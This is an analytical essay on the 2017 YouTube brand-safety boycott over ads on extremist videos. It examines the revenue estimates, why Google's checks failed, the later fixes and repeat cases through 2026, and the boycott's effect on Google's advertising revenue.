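Press reports in March 2017 put extremists' total earnings from the ads at about £250,000, an estimate made without access to payment records. Such estimates usually multiply a video's views by a typical payment per thousand views. The Times used $7.60 (£6.14) per thousand, though City AM noted that The Times had given no overall total. At that rate, £250,000 corresponds to about 41 million views.

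The rate is the weakest part of the sum. cool.co traced the $7.60 to a New York Times article from 2014, where it was the price that advertisers paid through one buyer. The uploader receives much less, because YouTube normally keeps 45 percent of the revenue and passes on 55 percent, which would reduce $7.60 to $4.18. Many views also carry no ad. The 2014 article put what reached the uploader at about $0.84 per thousand views, a figure consistent with an ad on one view in five:

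$7.60 × 0.55 × 0.20 ≈ $0.84

At $0.84 per thousand views, a video with a million views would earn its uploader about $840, compared with $7,600 at the higher rate, and the same 41 million views would yield about £28,000 instead of £250,000. cool.co argued that even $0.84 may be too high for an extremist channel, because fewer advertisers want the space and the price falls.

The Times also changed its unit from one report to the next. In February it reported payments of $5 to $8 per thousand "clicks or views", and on 21 March about £6 per thousand clicks. Far fewer people click on an ad than see it, so a rate paid per thousand clicks would earn a tiny fraction of what the same rate would earn per thousand views.

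Some uploaders received nothing, because when a video uses somebody else's music, the payment may go to the song's owner. The Times found this on a Combat 18 video that carried ads for Argos and Marie Curie, although the song was a white-power anthem by a band called Final War.

The newspapers, which compete with Google for advertising, had an interest in a larger number than Google did. The lower figure rests on better arithmetic. But MPs and advertisers were not objecting mainly to the amount. Uploaders needed Google's approval to carry ads, which could take from a few days to a few weeks, and The Times found that supporters of extremism appeared to have obtained it.

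### How the advertisers came back

By May 2017, RBS and McDonald's had returned. WARC, an advertising research service, reported that McDonald's did so "after assurances had been made". Marks & Spencer and Channel 4 were still waiting for stronger guarantees. Core Media, a Dublin agency group, had paused all its YouTube and display campaigns in March. It later restarted with buying that The Irish Times' *Core Media restarts ‘limited’ advertising on YouTube* called "very controlled".

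Johnson & Johnson and Nestlé had returned to YouTube by the summer. Marketing Dive reported that YouTube lost 5 percent of its top North American advertisers at the peak of the boycott. Research Live's *Advertisers returning to YouTube* reported that 508 brands advertised through Google Preferred in May, up from 217 in January. Google Preferred was a more expensive package of ads on YouTube's most popular channels. The count doesn't show how much each brand spent, but it suggests that advertisers were willing to buy on YouTube when they had a better idea of which channels they would get.

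It's hard to date some advertisers' return to YouTube exactly, because trackers and companies disagreed. MediaRadar, a firm that monitors ads, found six of 13 American boycotters running ads on YouTube in June, including AT&T, Verizon and Walmart. Walmart said it had not returned, and AT&T dated its own return to January 2019. Verizon's return became public only in August, when Tubefilter (2017) reported that Verizon had hired Integral Ad Science to check its placements. The trackers might have picked up ads bought by local dealers or subsidiaries.

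Allan Thygesen, Google's president for the Americas, said in December that most advertisers that had paused were back, though some high-end brands remained cautious, according to Axios' *Google* (2017).

Procter & Gamble returned in April 2018 on stricter terms. It would advertise only on videos it had reviewed and approved, from fewer than 10,000 channels, down from about 3 million.

In March 2017, AT&T demanded that Google ensure the problem would not happen again. It returned 22 months later. Carter wrote that the company and Google had run three tests of a system that avoids a custom list of categories, including violence, hate speech and adult content. The last test produced a "near-zero" number of ads beside offensive or unapproved content. AT&T accepted this although it had asked for more, and the tests gave it much better evidence than a promise would have.

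The British government stayed away longest of the main advertisers. According to Aiken's *Safeguarding government advertising online*, it returned in September 2020, three and a half years after its "temporary restriction" began. Before returning, it ran pilot campaigns for naval recruitment and the Covid-19 Test and Trace service, with independent monitoring of where the ads appeared. It also adopted rules that bar all its online ads from funding harmful content or running beside it.

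## Why did the existing checks miss the extremist videos?

In 2016, according to Harris, Google barred ads from 300 million videos and removed more than 100,000 publishers from AdSense, the programme through which website owners and uploaders earn money from ads. But it approved uploaders before it could know what they would post, and it relied on viewers to report bad videos already online. Advertisers could exclude only what they or Google had identified, and some never saw a list of the videos that had carried their ads.

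### Approving the uploader

Anyone with an email address could post a video on YouTube. To earn money from it, an uploader had to apply through AdSense, but Google approved the account rather than each later video. An applicant could get approved with harmless material and post propaganda a month later. ISBA, the British advertisers' association, complained in *More needs to be done now* that Google placed ads on new uploads immediately, before classifying them.

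Google could not have had people watch every video in advance. Uploaders added 400 hours of video a minute, or 576,000 hours a day, so watching it all would have taken 72,000 people working eight hours a day.

In evidence to MPs on 14 March, Google vice-president Peter Barron described two other gaps (Home Affairs Committee, *Hate Crime and its Violent Consequences*, 2017). The video on The Times's front page was among those with payments tied to the music, so rejecting the uploader's application might not have kept ads off it.

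Google's rules also permitted some of the placements. Barron said some of the videos The Times found broke the rules for ads but not the looser rules for staying on YouTube, and others broke neither. He cited nasheeds, Islamic songs that may mention battles or speak broadly of jihad. Even a reviewer who applied the rules perfectly would have let ads run on such a song.

### Waiting for a flag

Google's method, which Barron called "notice and takedown", relied on viewers and outside experts to flag videos. They sent about 200,000 flags a day, so reviewing 98 percent of them within 24 hours still left about 4,000 waiting longer. The 24 hours began only when someone flagged a video, which might have carried ads for months by then. An extremist channel's regular viewers are also the people least likely to complain about it.

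National Action was one of the few groups the British government had banned, yet one of its videos stayed on YouTube until the MPs' committee reported it. Google then removed it within a couple of hours. When Yvette Cooper asked whether Google looked for such material itself, Barron replied, "We don't proactively search for this content." He cited the European Union's e-commerce directive, which made platforms responsible for unlawful material once somebody had notified them of it. Cooper asked whether the directive prevented searches, and he did not say that it did.

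The Counter Extremism Project's *Google's Blog Raises Serious Questions* quotes a later statement by Google that software had found and assessed more than half of the terrorism-related content the company had removed in the previous six months. Barron may have meant only searches by staff, since he also told the MPs that Google used technology where it worked.

Google had trained its software to recognise copyrighted material and pornography, but engineers found that it did not account for context, according to Business Standard. An Isis flag, for example, can appear in a news report as well as in propaganda. Google had newer models that might have done better. Its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said in Bloomberg News' *Google changes ad policy again* (2017) that the company had not used them on this "because it was a tiny, tiny problem" and its resources were limited.

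Some videos stayed online even after people had reviewed them. The committee had complained about one by David Duke, an American white supremacist, titled "Jews admit organising white genocide". Barron agreed that the statement was antisemitic, but Google's lawyers and policy staff had debated the video and decided it did not break the rules. The committee later found recruitment videos for banned jihadi and neo-Nazi groups still online after it had reported them, according to WiredGov, a site that republishes government announcements.

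### Exclusions that needed a name or a label

Advertisers could block channels, words and topics. But somebody at Mercedes-Benz or its agency would have had to hear of the channel that carried *Beautiful Nasheed* before they could block it. Blocking the word "nasheed" would also have excluded ordinary religious songs. In 2021 The Markup found that even Google's secret list of hate terms, meant to stop advertisers from finding videos on those subjects, covered "heil hitler" but missed "14 words", a white-supremacist slogan.

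Topic exclusions depended on Google's labels. Brittin (2017) told advertisers in *Why Google Europe chief Matt Brittin is sorry about extremist content* that they could choose what to appear against "within what's classified as being safe for advertising". An advertiser that excluded politics or conflict could still appear on such a video if Google had mislabelled it or not yet labelled it.

Brittin also said some advertisers had controls but "weren't fully using them", then conceded that "if the controls are there but they're too complex, that's our problem". Phil Smith, ISBA's director general, answered in The Drum's *ISBA calls for Google to cease selling inventory on YouTube* (2017) that if advertisers needed lessons in the tools, Google should explain why the tools were so complicated.

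Brittin was probably right about some advertisers, though he gave no number. But even a diligent advertiser lacked controls that Google announced only the next day. Google promised a way to exclude sites and channels from all of an advertiser's campaigns at once (Schindler, 2017, *Expanded safeguards for advertisers*). Until then, an agency running 20 campaigns had to make sure all 20 had the right exclusion list. AdExchanger reported that Google was also bringing to YouTube some controls over high-risk content that it had offered only on the Google Display Network. Advertisers who reserved YouTube space in advance could exclude channels but not individual videos or words (Hickman, 2017, *How YouTube is strengthening brand safety controls*), although Google vetted that space more closely.

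### Reports without the videos

Schindler also promised to extend reports on individual videos to all advertisers "in the coming months". So in March, some advertisers could see how many impressions they had bought on YouTube but not which videos their ads had run on.

Channel 4, the British broadcaster, learned about its ad placements when a Times reporter phoned for its reaction. Dan Brooke, its marketing chief, recounted the call in Digiday's *Totally unacceptable* and said he had immediately pulled all the broadcaster's ads. A full placement report might not have warned him much sooner, because someone would have had to pick out the bad videos among thousands of titles, and a title like *Beautiful Nasheed* doesn't look alarming.

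### One ad in 100,000

Schindler told the news site Recode that "very very very small numbers" of ads had run on unsafe videos, according to Gizmodo. Tubefilter's *YouTube Further Updates Ad Safeguards* (2017) gave Google's thousandth of a percent as a thousandth, which made the problem sound 100 times larger. Taking Google's figure as the rate:

0.001% = 1 in 100,000

100,000,000 impressions ÷ 100,000 = 1,000 ads on flagged videos

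By Schindler's figure, the bicycle retailer's 3.3 million impressions would include 33 such ads, costing about 10p in all. That fits Brittin's remark that advertisers had spent "pennies not pounds" on these placements.

But even this rate would affect nearly every large advertiser. A brand that buys a million impressions should expect ten bad ones. If they fall at random, its chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. A reporter could therefore find ads for many famous brands on extremist videos even if none of those brands had been unusually careless.

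An advertiser checking a random sample of its own placements would have had trouble finding even one ad on an extremist video. If a share p of placements is bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives n ≈ 3/p, so at a rate of 1 in 100,000 the advertiser would need to check about 300,000 placements to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad one.

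| Placements checked | Chance of finding a bad one | Time at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 14 hours |
| 60,000 | 45% | 83 hours |
| 100,000 | 63% | 139 hours |
| 300,000 | 95% | 417 hours |

At $15 an hour, the largest audit would cost about $6,250, which a big advertiser could afford. But if reviewers spent a minute on each video, the same audit would take 5,000 hours.

Reporters had a much easier task because they looked for extremist videos first and then waited for an ad. Their chance of success depended on how many views of those videos showed an ad, not on the share of all ads that ran on them. If one view in five had an ad, 14 views would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, which would take about a quarter of an hour at a minute per view.

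Eric Feinberg, an American marketing executive, ran a company called Gipec that did such searches. It looked for words and computer code linked to terrorism and hate groups, and he sent links and screenshots to journalists in Britain and the United States, according to Communicate Online's *There’s a fix behind the Google/YouTube crisis. It’s patented*. He co-owned a patent on a detection system, so he stood to gain from the alarm. But his method didn't require inside knowledge of Google's auctions, and Google could have run the same searches.

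The true rate was almost certainly higher than Schindler's figure, which left out videos that nobody had flagged. Bloomberg News reported that within two weeks, with newer software and more reviewers, Google had marked five times as many videos unsafe for ads as it had before. The rate may not have been five times higher, because Google had also tightened its rules and the comparison counts videos, not impressions. At five times Schindler's rate, 5,000 of every 100 million ads would have run on unsafe videos, and an auditor would have needed to check only 60,000 placements to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

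### Did people simply check too late?

Flags and reports came after the ads had run, so even a perfect reviewer could only limit the damage. That explains why the checks missed the National Action video, which Google removed within hours of hearing about it.

But Google also had years of warning that extremist videos were carrying ads. In February 2016 an ad for US presidential candidate Bernie Sanders ran before a jihadist video, and the following month a Gipec researcher found a Donald Trump ad beside two videos with Isis connections, according to Fortune (2016). Oxfam and the BBC had been involved in a similar case two years earlier. These reports should have prompted the searches that Barron said Google did not make, so lateness was not the whole problem. Faster review would not have helped with the Duke video either, because Google's staff examined it and left it up.

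### Defaults that let unknown videos through

ISBA proposed holding new videos back from advertising, which implies that the mistake happened when Google made an unknown video eligible for ads, before any reviewer was involved.

This explanation fits the record best. Google could not review 576,000 hours of video a day, but it did not have to sell ads on all of them. On 21 March, Schindler announced stricter default settings that let advertisers choose whether to accept broader content. Hickman reported that by April Google was excluding politics and religion by default for advertisers who reserved space in advance. A cautious default was therefore workable for at least some buyers.

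Waiting to label each video before running ads on it would not have solved everything, because Google's software might have mislabelled the propaganda and the company's rules allowed ads on some of the videos that embarrassed advertisers. Brittin also pointed out that a blanket ban on political or war videos would take money from news organisations and documentary makers. That is a good reason not to ban whole subjects, but it doesn't justify running ads on a video before classifying it.

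### Who gained from volume?

Hicham Felter, an ISBA spokesman, said the "volume and speed" of programmatic trading increased the risk of unsafe placements. He told The Times that advertisers suspected the growth of this trading was "being fuelled by the profit media agencies can make" and not by better results.

There was some evidence for the suspicion. An American investigation reported in June 2016 that some agencies steered clients towards digital advertising out of self-interest, and that clients had paid for ads on fake or obscure sites. One source described a client committing $50 million to ad space that the agency secured for $30 million. The six big agency groups denied wrongdoing. GroupM said its customers could choose between fully auditable costs and guaranteed prices without full audit rights. ISBA was not neutral either, since it represented the agencies' customers and was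 promoting its own model contract.

Hidden mark-ups might explain why agencies recommended cheap space, but they aren't evidence that agencies knowingly accepted extremist videos. Havas also had a financial reason to keep buying, yet it paused its British clients' spending before most advertisers acted.

The argument is stronger against Google. It earned almost nothing from the extremist videos themselves, but by running ads on new uploads immediately, it could sell space that a waiting period would have held back. Schindler's claim that resources were limited is also hard to accept. Barron put the company's 2016 operating profit at around $20 billion, and Chuka Umunna, an MP on the committee, put it at $30.4 billion. Google could have used its newer software earlier, but gave the work low priority.

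### A small error and a large scandal

Schindler said the problem had "always been a small problem" until someone "decided to put a bit more of a spotlight" on it. He told Bloomberg, in remarks repeated by Business Insider, that asking for complete safety was "very, very, very unrealistic".

He was right that any system handling so many ads will make some mistakes, and the newspapers' findings don't contradict his rate. But advertisers were worried about their brands, not the 10p. In The Drum's *YouTube ad misplacement error signals hazards of monetising freedom of speech* (2014), Bob Wootton of ISBA had already warned of the damage that "just a tiny number" of bad placements could do to a brand. A few hundred people may see an ad on a propaganda video, but far more will see a screenshot of it in a newspaper.

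The rate also obscures the fact that these placements weren't random. Many were on videos that openly promoted Isis or Combat 18, which anyone could find by searching YouTube for the group's name.

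## What did Google and the advertisers change, and did the placements stop?

Between March 2017 and early 2018, Google made it harder for a channel to carry ads, gave advertisers stricter settings and trained software to look for extremist videos that nobody had reported. Some advertisers shortened their lists of sites where their ads could run, and JPMorgan Chase cut its list by almost 99 percent. The placements did not stop, and outsiders found well-known brands' ads on a Nazi channel in 2018 and on the channels of sanctioned Iranian organisations in 2026.

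### Where each of Google's changes acts

| Stage | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Before a channel may carry ads | 10,000 lifetime views, then a review of the channel | April 2017 |
| Before a channel may carry ads | 1,000 subscribers, and 4,000 hours watched in the past 12 months | January 2018 |
| When an advertiser sets up a campaign | Stricter default settings, and exclusions that cover the whole account | Announced March 2017 |
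| When an advertiser sets up a campaign | A choice of three levels of suitability | Announced January 2018 |
| Once a video is online | Software flags suspected extremist videos for human review | June 2017 |
| Once a video is online | No ads on inflammatory religious or supremacist videos, even if they break no rule | Announced June 2017 |
| Before an ad runs on Google Preferred | People check the channels and videos | Announced January 2018 |
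| After an ad has run | A faster route for complaints, and reports on individual videos | Announced March 2017 |

The new defaults protected advertisers that left their settings unchanged, but they still relied on Google's labels, and an advertiser still had to know a channel's name to exclude it. Schindler said Google would soon resolve advertisers' complaints in less than a few hours, but as with the old 24-hour review, the process began only after somebody noticed the ad.

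YouTube's requirement that channels have 10,000 views before carrying advertising took effect in April 2017. *YouTube Reserves Advertising to Channels with 10,000 Views* (Kaufman, 2017) reports that YouTube had been working on the threshold since November 2016, so the boycotts did not prompt the idea. Bardin (2017) wrote in YouTube's announcement that the threshold would give the company enough information to judge a channel. Uploaders probably received $0.84 per thousand views, so 10,000 views would have earned them only about $8.

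The review still did not cover what a channel posted afterward. Google (2018) tried to address this when it raised the threshold the following January. It said it would automatically evaluate channels already in the YouTube Partner Program, which shares ad revenue with uploaders, and remove any that broke its rules repeatedly or egregiously.

Google also wanted measures that were harder to fake than a view count. If people watch a video for four minutes on average, a channel needs 60,000 views in a year to reach the required 4,000 hours. Channels that met the new threshold still made up more than 95 percent of YouTube's reach for advertisers, so Google gave up little ad space. The small channels that no longer qualified for ads lost more, relative to their size. But a threshold based on audience size does not keep ads off a popular extremist's channel.

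Google Preferred was the only place where Google promised that people would check videos before ads ran on them. This was feasible because the package covered only YouTube's most popular channels. Google planned to finish checking the American channels by mid-February 2018 and the rest by the end of March.

On ordinary websites, Google began removing ads from single pages instead of whole sites, using technology it had started developing in 2015. MarTech's *Timeline* dates the change to 26 April 2017 for hate speech and 15 May for all other violations. Spencer (2018) reported in *An advertising ecosystem that works for everyone* that Google took ads off 2 million pages a month in 2017 and removed 320,000 publishers, up from more than 100,000 the year before. Only 8,700 of the pages had broken its widened policy on discrimination and intolerance. Spencer's totals don't show whether hateful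 pages were rare in Google's network or Google missed most of them.

### From judging complaints to training software

Until June 2017, a YouTube reviewer who looked at a flagged video usually settled the fate of that video alone. YouTube then began using reviewers' decisions as training examples for a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new material:

1. Reviewers watch videos and label them as violent extremism or not.
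2. Engineers train the classifier on the labelled videos.
3. The classifier scores other videos, including ones that nobody has complained about.
4. It sends the likely violations to reviewers, who decide whether to remove them.
5. Those decisions can serve as new training examples.

In March 2017, Barron told MPs that Google did not proactively search for violent extremist content. YouTube reported in October, in *An update on our commitment to fight violent extremist content online*, that its staff had reviewed over a million videos for this purpose. By December the figure was nearly 2 million, as chief executive Susan Wojcicki wrote in *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*. Software was by then searching for such material continuously.

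The reported results improved quickly. YouTube said in October that 83 percent of the videos it removed for violent extremism in the previous month came down before any person flagged them. In December, Wojcicki wrote that software had flagged 98 percent of such removals, and that nearly 70 percent came within eight hours of upload. MarTech described the October figure as removals without human intervention, but YouTube had said only that nobody flagged the videos first, and its software passed suspect videos to people for review.

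The 98 percent rate is the share of removed videos that software flagged, so it doesn't measure how many extremist videos YouTube missed. If uploaders posted 1,000 extremist videos and YouTube removed 500, 490 of them flagged by software, the rate would be 98 percent even though half the videos were still online.

YouTube's first enforcement report was more useful to advertisers because it included the share of videos removed before anyone watched them. In the last three months of 2017, YouTube removed 8 million videos for all kinds of violation, including spam. Software flagged 6.7 million of them, and 76 percent of those came down before anybody had watched them, according to eWeek's *Google Removed 8M YouTube Videos for Policy Violations in Q4 2017*. No ad can run beside a video that nobody watches, so about 5.1 million of the 8 million could not have embarrassed an advertiser. The other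 2.9 million had been online long enough for someone to watch or flag them.

Wojcicki also promised to bring the number of people working on rule-breaking content to over 10,000 in 2018. That figure was a total for the whole of Google, and she didn't say how many people already did this work, as Streaming Media's *YouTube Will Grow Video Moderation Team to Over 10,000 in 2018* pointed out. Many outlets misreported it. An AFP headline, *10,000 Google staff set to police YouTube content* (2017), suggested a force devoted to YouTube, and others wrote of 10,000 new staff.

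Even if all 10,000 people had watched new YouTube uploads for eight hours a day, they would have covered 80,000 of the 576,000 hours uploaded each day, or about 14 percent. Labelling examples was a better use of their time, because each label could affect how the software treated many other videos. But a classifier also reproduces its labellers' mistakes, and learns only the subjects they have labelled. In December 2017 YouTube had only just begun training its software on hate speech and child safety.

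Google's rules allowed some of the videos, such as the David Duke video that its staff had debated and left up, so better detection wouldn't have helped with them. In June, Google announced a policy that dealt with some of these. Videos with "controversial religious or supremacist content" could stay on YouTube behind a warning, but without ads, comments or recommendations.

### JPMorgan Chase's 5,000 sites

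The American bank JPMorgan Chase was advertising on about 400,000 websites a month when a New York Times reporter pointed out a Chase ad on a site called Hillary 4 Prison. Marketing Dive reported that the controversy over YouTube also influenced the bank, which pulled its ads from YouTube and began approving sites and channels in advance.

According to WARC, the bank looked through 30 days of records for the 400,000 sites and found that only 12,000, or 3 percent, had produced any activity beyond an impression, such as a click. An employee then opened all 12,000 and rejected about 7,000, which left an allowlist of 5,000. Torres (2017), in *A JP Morgan intern who had to click on 12,000 websites*, identified the employee as a recent graduate on a training programme and took the 30 days to be the time the checking took. If so, a month of eight-hour working days would have allowed less than a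 minute per site, enough to spot a site like Hillary 4 Prison but not to read much of it.

Kristin Lemkau, the bank's chief marketing officer, said the cost of impressions and the visibility of the ads had hardly changed. "It's only been a few days", she added, "but we haven't seen any deterioration on our performance metrics."

A few days are too short to detect a modest loss. Suppose the ads normally bring in 1,000 new customers a week, or about 430 in three days. Chance alone would often move a three-day total by about 40 customers (twice the square root of 430), or nearly 10 percent, so a real fall of 5 percent would not stand out. Some customers also sign up weeks after seeing an ad, so the first few days partly reflect the old campaign.

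The bank also had no control group. Other advertisers were pulling their spending in the same week, which might have made ad space cheaper and hidden a loss. The bank could have kept a randomly chosen tenth of its audience on the old list for a month and compared the two groups' sign-ups and costs. Without such a test, nobody can know what results the bank would have had with all 400,000 sites.

The bank's choice of sites partly explains the result. The 388,000 sites without activity had produced no clicks that month, so dropping them could not reduce clicks. The 7,000 rejected sites had produced activity, so dropping them could have hurt results. Either the approved sites made up for the lost activity or that activity had been worth little.

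Jake Davidow, the bank's head of media buying, gave somewhat better evidence at a conference in October 2017. The list had been in use for months by then, and he said that "everything kind of stayed the same", according to AdExchanger's *Brand Safety In 2017*. He described 98 percent of the original addresses as "rubbish to begin with". This was still a before-and-after comparison, made by a bank that had been publicly praised for its decision. But it does show that a large advertiser could spend at its usual scale on a few thousand sites, which is the hardest point for critics of allowlists to explain away. The result is much less relevant to a small retailer, which may need to reach a few thousand particular people on whatever sites they read.

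Six months after JPMorgan Chase cut its list to 5,000 sites, it was advertising on about 10,000, according to Digiday's *After cutting back site list in March, JPMorgan Chase has doubled*, although AdExchanger put the figure at about 7,000. Ken Van Every of DataXu, the DSP company, guessed that the bank had added publishers who asked to be included. He expected the extra sites to add little reach because the most popular ones were probably already on the list. Marc Goldberg, who ran the brand-safety firm Trust Metrics, said that neither kind of list was something to "set and forget". Business Insider later reported that the bank had also developed its own algorithm.

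### Children's videos, 2017 and 2019

Advertisers pulled back again in November 2017, eight months after Google's new rules. They objected to ads on videos that showed children in violent or sexualised ways, and to obscene comments beneath videos for children. AdExchanger also reported on strange videos aimed at children on the YouTube Kids app, including one in which Peppa Pig visits a slaughterhouse. Kidscreen's *YouTube to enlist 10,000 workers to moderate content* (2017) described the December promise as coming amid growing press coverage of such videos.

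The changes since March had focused on extremism and hate. A channel full of disturbing cartoons could have passed 10,000 views without being flagged by a classifier trained on Isis propaganda.

In February 2019, Nestlé and Disney suspended advertising on YouTube after British newspapers reported that paedophiles were using the comments to mark moments in children's videos, according to Home Office (2019), a British government summary of the day's press. A reviewer who watched one of these videos before approving it might have found nothing wrong, because other people added the harmful comments later. YouTube had known about the problem since at least 2017, when Wojcicki announced new comment-moderation tools and said the company was shutting down some comment sections.

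### CNN's 300 companies

In April 2018, CNN reported that ads from more than 300 companies and organisations had run on channels promoting white nationalism, Nazism, paedophilia, conspiracy theories and North Korean propaganda. *Ads From Hundreds of Major Companies Have Been Placed on Extremist Videos* (Abrams, 2018) listed Amazon, Netflix and Facebook among the advertisers. According to VideoNuze, ads from five American government agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control, also ran on these channels.

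CNN's number is not comparable with the 250 companies of March 2017, because CNN counted companies whose ads had appeared on the channels, while The Times had counted companies that stopped advertising. Outsiders can also collect a long list of brands from very few videos. MediaPost's *Watchdog Finds Big Brands Running Ads On Anti-LGBTQ+ YouTube Channels* reports that the campaign group Eko found ads for 125 well-known brands on 13 videos.

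CNN's examples do show that YouTube failed to screen out some extremist channels before letting them earn money from ads. CNN's *YouTube ran ads from hundreds of brands on extremist channels* (2018) reported that one was a Nazi channel run by Brian Ruhe, who confirmed that it had been earning money from ads. The higher threshold had applied to existing channels since 20 February. Ruhe might have earned his money before then, but the threshold would not have excluded a Nazi channel with enough subscribers. MarTech's *YouTube ads found on extremist content channels, reigniting company’s brand safety issues* reported that YouTube deleted one of the channels CNN had named and stopped another from earning money.

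Under Armour, the sportswear company, paused its YouTube advertising. It said it had strong guidelines and wanted to understand how the ads had "slipped through the guardrails". YouTube replied that it removes ads from videos that break its policies, and that even acceptable videos won't suit every brand.

### Sanctioned channels, June 2026

Tech Transparency Project's *YouTube Profits Off U.S.-Sanctioned Iranians Amid Middle East Conflict*, published on 11 June 2026, reported ads on 84 YouTube channels. Fifty-six belonged to people or organisations under direct U.S. sanctions, and 28 to the Iranian government or its officials. The nonprofit searched YouTube for names on the sanctions list and for Iranian officials, and every channel it identified carried ads. The brands included Subaru, Verizon and TurboTax. An ad recruiting staff for U.S. Customs and Border Protection ran on the channel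 of an Iranian ministry.

Unlike in the 2017 placements, many of these videos were dull. Bahman Group, a carmaker under sanctions for supporting a paramilitary force, posted videos promoting its cars and trucks, and Pasargad Bank promoted its banking services. A trade group whose ad appeared on Bahman's channel said it excluded violent, conflict-related and sensational content, but those exclusions don't cover a video promoting a truck. Google needed to check who owned the channels, and its own products had some of that information. Its AI summary identified Bahman's channel as official, and its search engine linked a sanctioned religious charity to the charity's YouTube channel.

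The Tech Transparency Project could not tell whether YouTube had paid any of the channels. In April 2017, Bardin had promised that YouTube would not run ads on a Partner Program channel until it reached 10,000 views. By 2026, an ad on a video did not prove that its uploader was in the program, and since 2023 YouTube had been hiding which channels were members.

YouTube removed eight of the channels during the research. After publication, Fars, an Iranian news agency on the list, said Google had blocked 75 channels, according to Siasat's *YouTube blocks Fars News Agency amid US sanctions scrutiny*. About that many of the listed channels had remained, although the 75 may not be exactly the same channels.

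### A hundred channels, October 2026

The other large case of 2026 concerns hate speech, as in 2017. For *Monetising Hate* (2026), the nonprofit Global Disinformation Index examined 100 English-language channels and estimated that they would earn $13.3 million from ads during the year, of which YouTube would keep about $6 million. One channel accounted for $2.2 million. The nonprofit found material on it that might break both YouTube's rules and German law. In September the channel was still online with ads and viewable from Germany.

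*Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube. Regulators Should Follow the Money* (Woods, 2026), by the organisation's policy research director, explains that five large language models labelled 19,297 videos and analysts checked 200 of them, about 1 percent, by hand. The revenue figures are estimates made without YouTube's payment records.

The researchers used the Council of Europe's definition of hate speech, which is broader than YouTube's, so YouTube's rules allow much of what they counted. Clare Melford, who runs the organisation, said in *Ad industry must stop funding hate, whistleblowers warn* (Breese, 2026) that a channel can repeatedly describe Muslims or migrants as criminals without YouTube acting, as long as it doesn't specifically incite violence. She didn't want YouTube to take down legal videos, but argued that earning money from them was "a privilege not a right".

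YouTube's supporters can fairly argue that 100 channels chosen for their hatefulness are weak evidence about the platform as a whole. The estimated $13.3 million is about one dollar in 4,500 of the $60 billion YouTube earned from ads and subscriptions in 2025. That share doesn't measure the rate of bad placements, because the researchers did not try to find every hateful channel. The total is easier to defend than the $2.2 million a year in ads on one channel that may have broken YouTube's own rules.

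### Rarer, perhaps, but for how long?

The placements may well have become rarer. AT&T found a "near-zero" number of bad placements in tests before its return in 2019, and software now catches many videos before anyone has seen them. But Google published no random sample from early 2017 to compare with its later ones, and the outsiders who found the later cases didn't sample at random.

They also could seldom say how long the ads had been running:

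| Case | Who found the ads | Evidence of how long they had run |
|---|---|---|
| Children's videos, November 2017 | Press reports | None given |
| Extremist channels, April 2018 | CNN | Ads ran "frequently" on Ruhe's channel before its deletion |
| Comments on children's videos, February 2019 | Press reports | None given, though similar comments had caused withdrawals 15 months earlier |
| Iranian channels, June 2026 | Tech Transparency Project | The airline Mahan Air's channel had been up for nearly six years, but the researchers saw its ads only at the end |
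| Hate speech, October 2026 | Global Disinformation Index | Ads were still running in September on one channel's videos from January to August |

Outsiders have also lost some of their ability to check what Google blocks. In response to the tests described in The Markup's *How We Discovered Google's Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021), Google blocked more hate terms in its search tool for ad placements. It also made the tool treat those terms like gibberish, so later testers could not tell a blocked term from a meaningless one.

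Reporting a video doesn't guarantee a response. In October 2026, Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* described a project that reported more than 300 videos about climate change to the two platforms and never heard back from YouTube. YouTube may treat reports of hate speech differently.

In Inside Track's *An Abdication of Responsibility*, senior figures from British agencies and advertising-technology companies wrote that people in their industry tell themselves that agencies can't see the whole supply chain and that it's up to the platforms to fix hateful content. They accepted that these claims were partly true, but called them "excuses not to act".

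YouTube's own records could show how long videos earn money before losing their ads, and Woods proposes that it publish that time and the amount earned. YouTube's reports now count the videos it removes but not those that stay online without ads. The Global Disinformation Index also wants advertisers to receive reports on individual channels and videos as standard, more than nine years after Schindler promised to extend video-level reports to all of them. The trade group that paid for the ad on the Iranian carmaker's channel told the Tech Transparency Project that it could not verify the placement.

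## What did the bad placements and the stricter filters cost, and whom?

Google's loss from the 2017 boycott was too small to stand out in its accounts. Experiments suggest that seeing an ad before an offensive video barely changes a viewer's opinion of the brand, but that customers who hear about such a placement may buy elsewhere. Uploaders and news publishers lost income when platforms and advertisers tightened their filters, and these losses are the hardest to measure.

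### Google's revenue

Ten days after the British government and Havas UK withdrew, Ingram (2017) reported in *Why the YouTube Ad Boycott Could Cost Google $750 Million* that the brokerage Nomura Instinet expected YouTube to bring in $10.2 billion that year. Its analysts thought the controversy and the cost of fixing the problem might reduce this by up to 7.5 percent, or roughly $750 million. RBC Capital Markets expected a minimal effect, because the affected business supplied only about a tenth of Google's revenue.

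Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not publish YouTube's ad revenue until three years later, when Alphabet (2020) gave figures for 2017 to 2019:

| Year | YouTube ad revenue | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $8.15 billion | Unknown, as Alphabet gave no figure for 2016 |
| 2018 | $11.16 billion | 37% |
| 2019 | $15.15 billion | 36% |

The 2017 figure is about $2 billion below Nomura's starting estimate, a gap almost three times as large as the loss Nomura predicted. The gap probably comes from an error in the estimate, because Google kept the actual number secret and Nomura may have included subscriptions, which Alphabet counts separately.

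Later growth is a better test. If the boycott cost $750 million, YouTube would otherwise have earned $8.9 billion in 2017, and its underlying growth would have been only 25 percent in 2018 before jumping to 36 percent in 2019. That is possible, but steady growth of 36 or 37 percent is a simpler explanation and makes a loss of that size unlikely.

The quarter from April to June 2017 should have shown the most damage. Revenue from Google's own sites, including search and YouTube, grew 20 percent to $18.4 billion, after growing 21 percent in the previous quarter. A $750 million loss spread evenly over the last nine months of the year would have taken about 1.6 percentage points off that growth. The actual slowdown of one point could reflect a smaller loss or ordinary variation. In July, Alphabet (2017) told investors that mobile search and YouTube had contributed most to the growth. Some advertisers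 had also left the outside websites that carry Google's ads, but revenue from those sites grew 13 percent, up from 9 percent in the previous quarter.

For the whole of 2017, Alphabet (2018) reported revenue of $110.9 billion, up 23 percent. Nomura's worst case was 0.7 percent of that.

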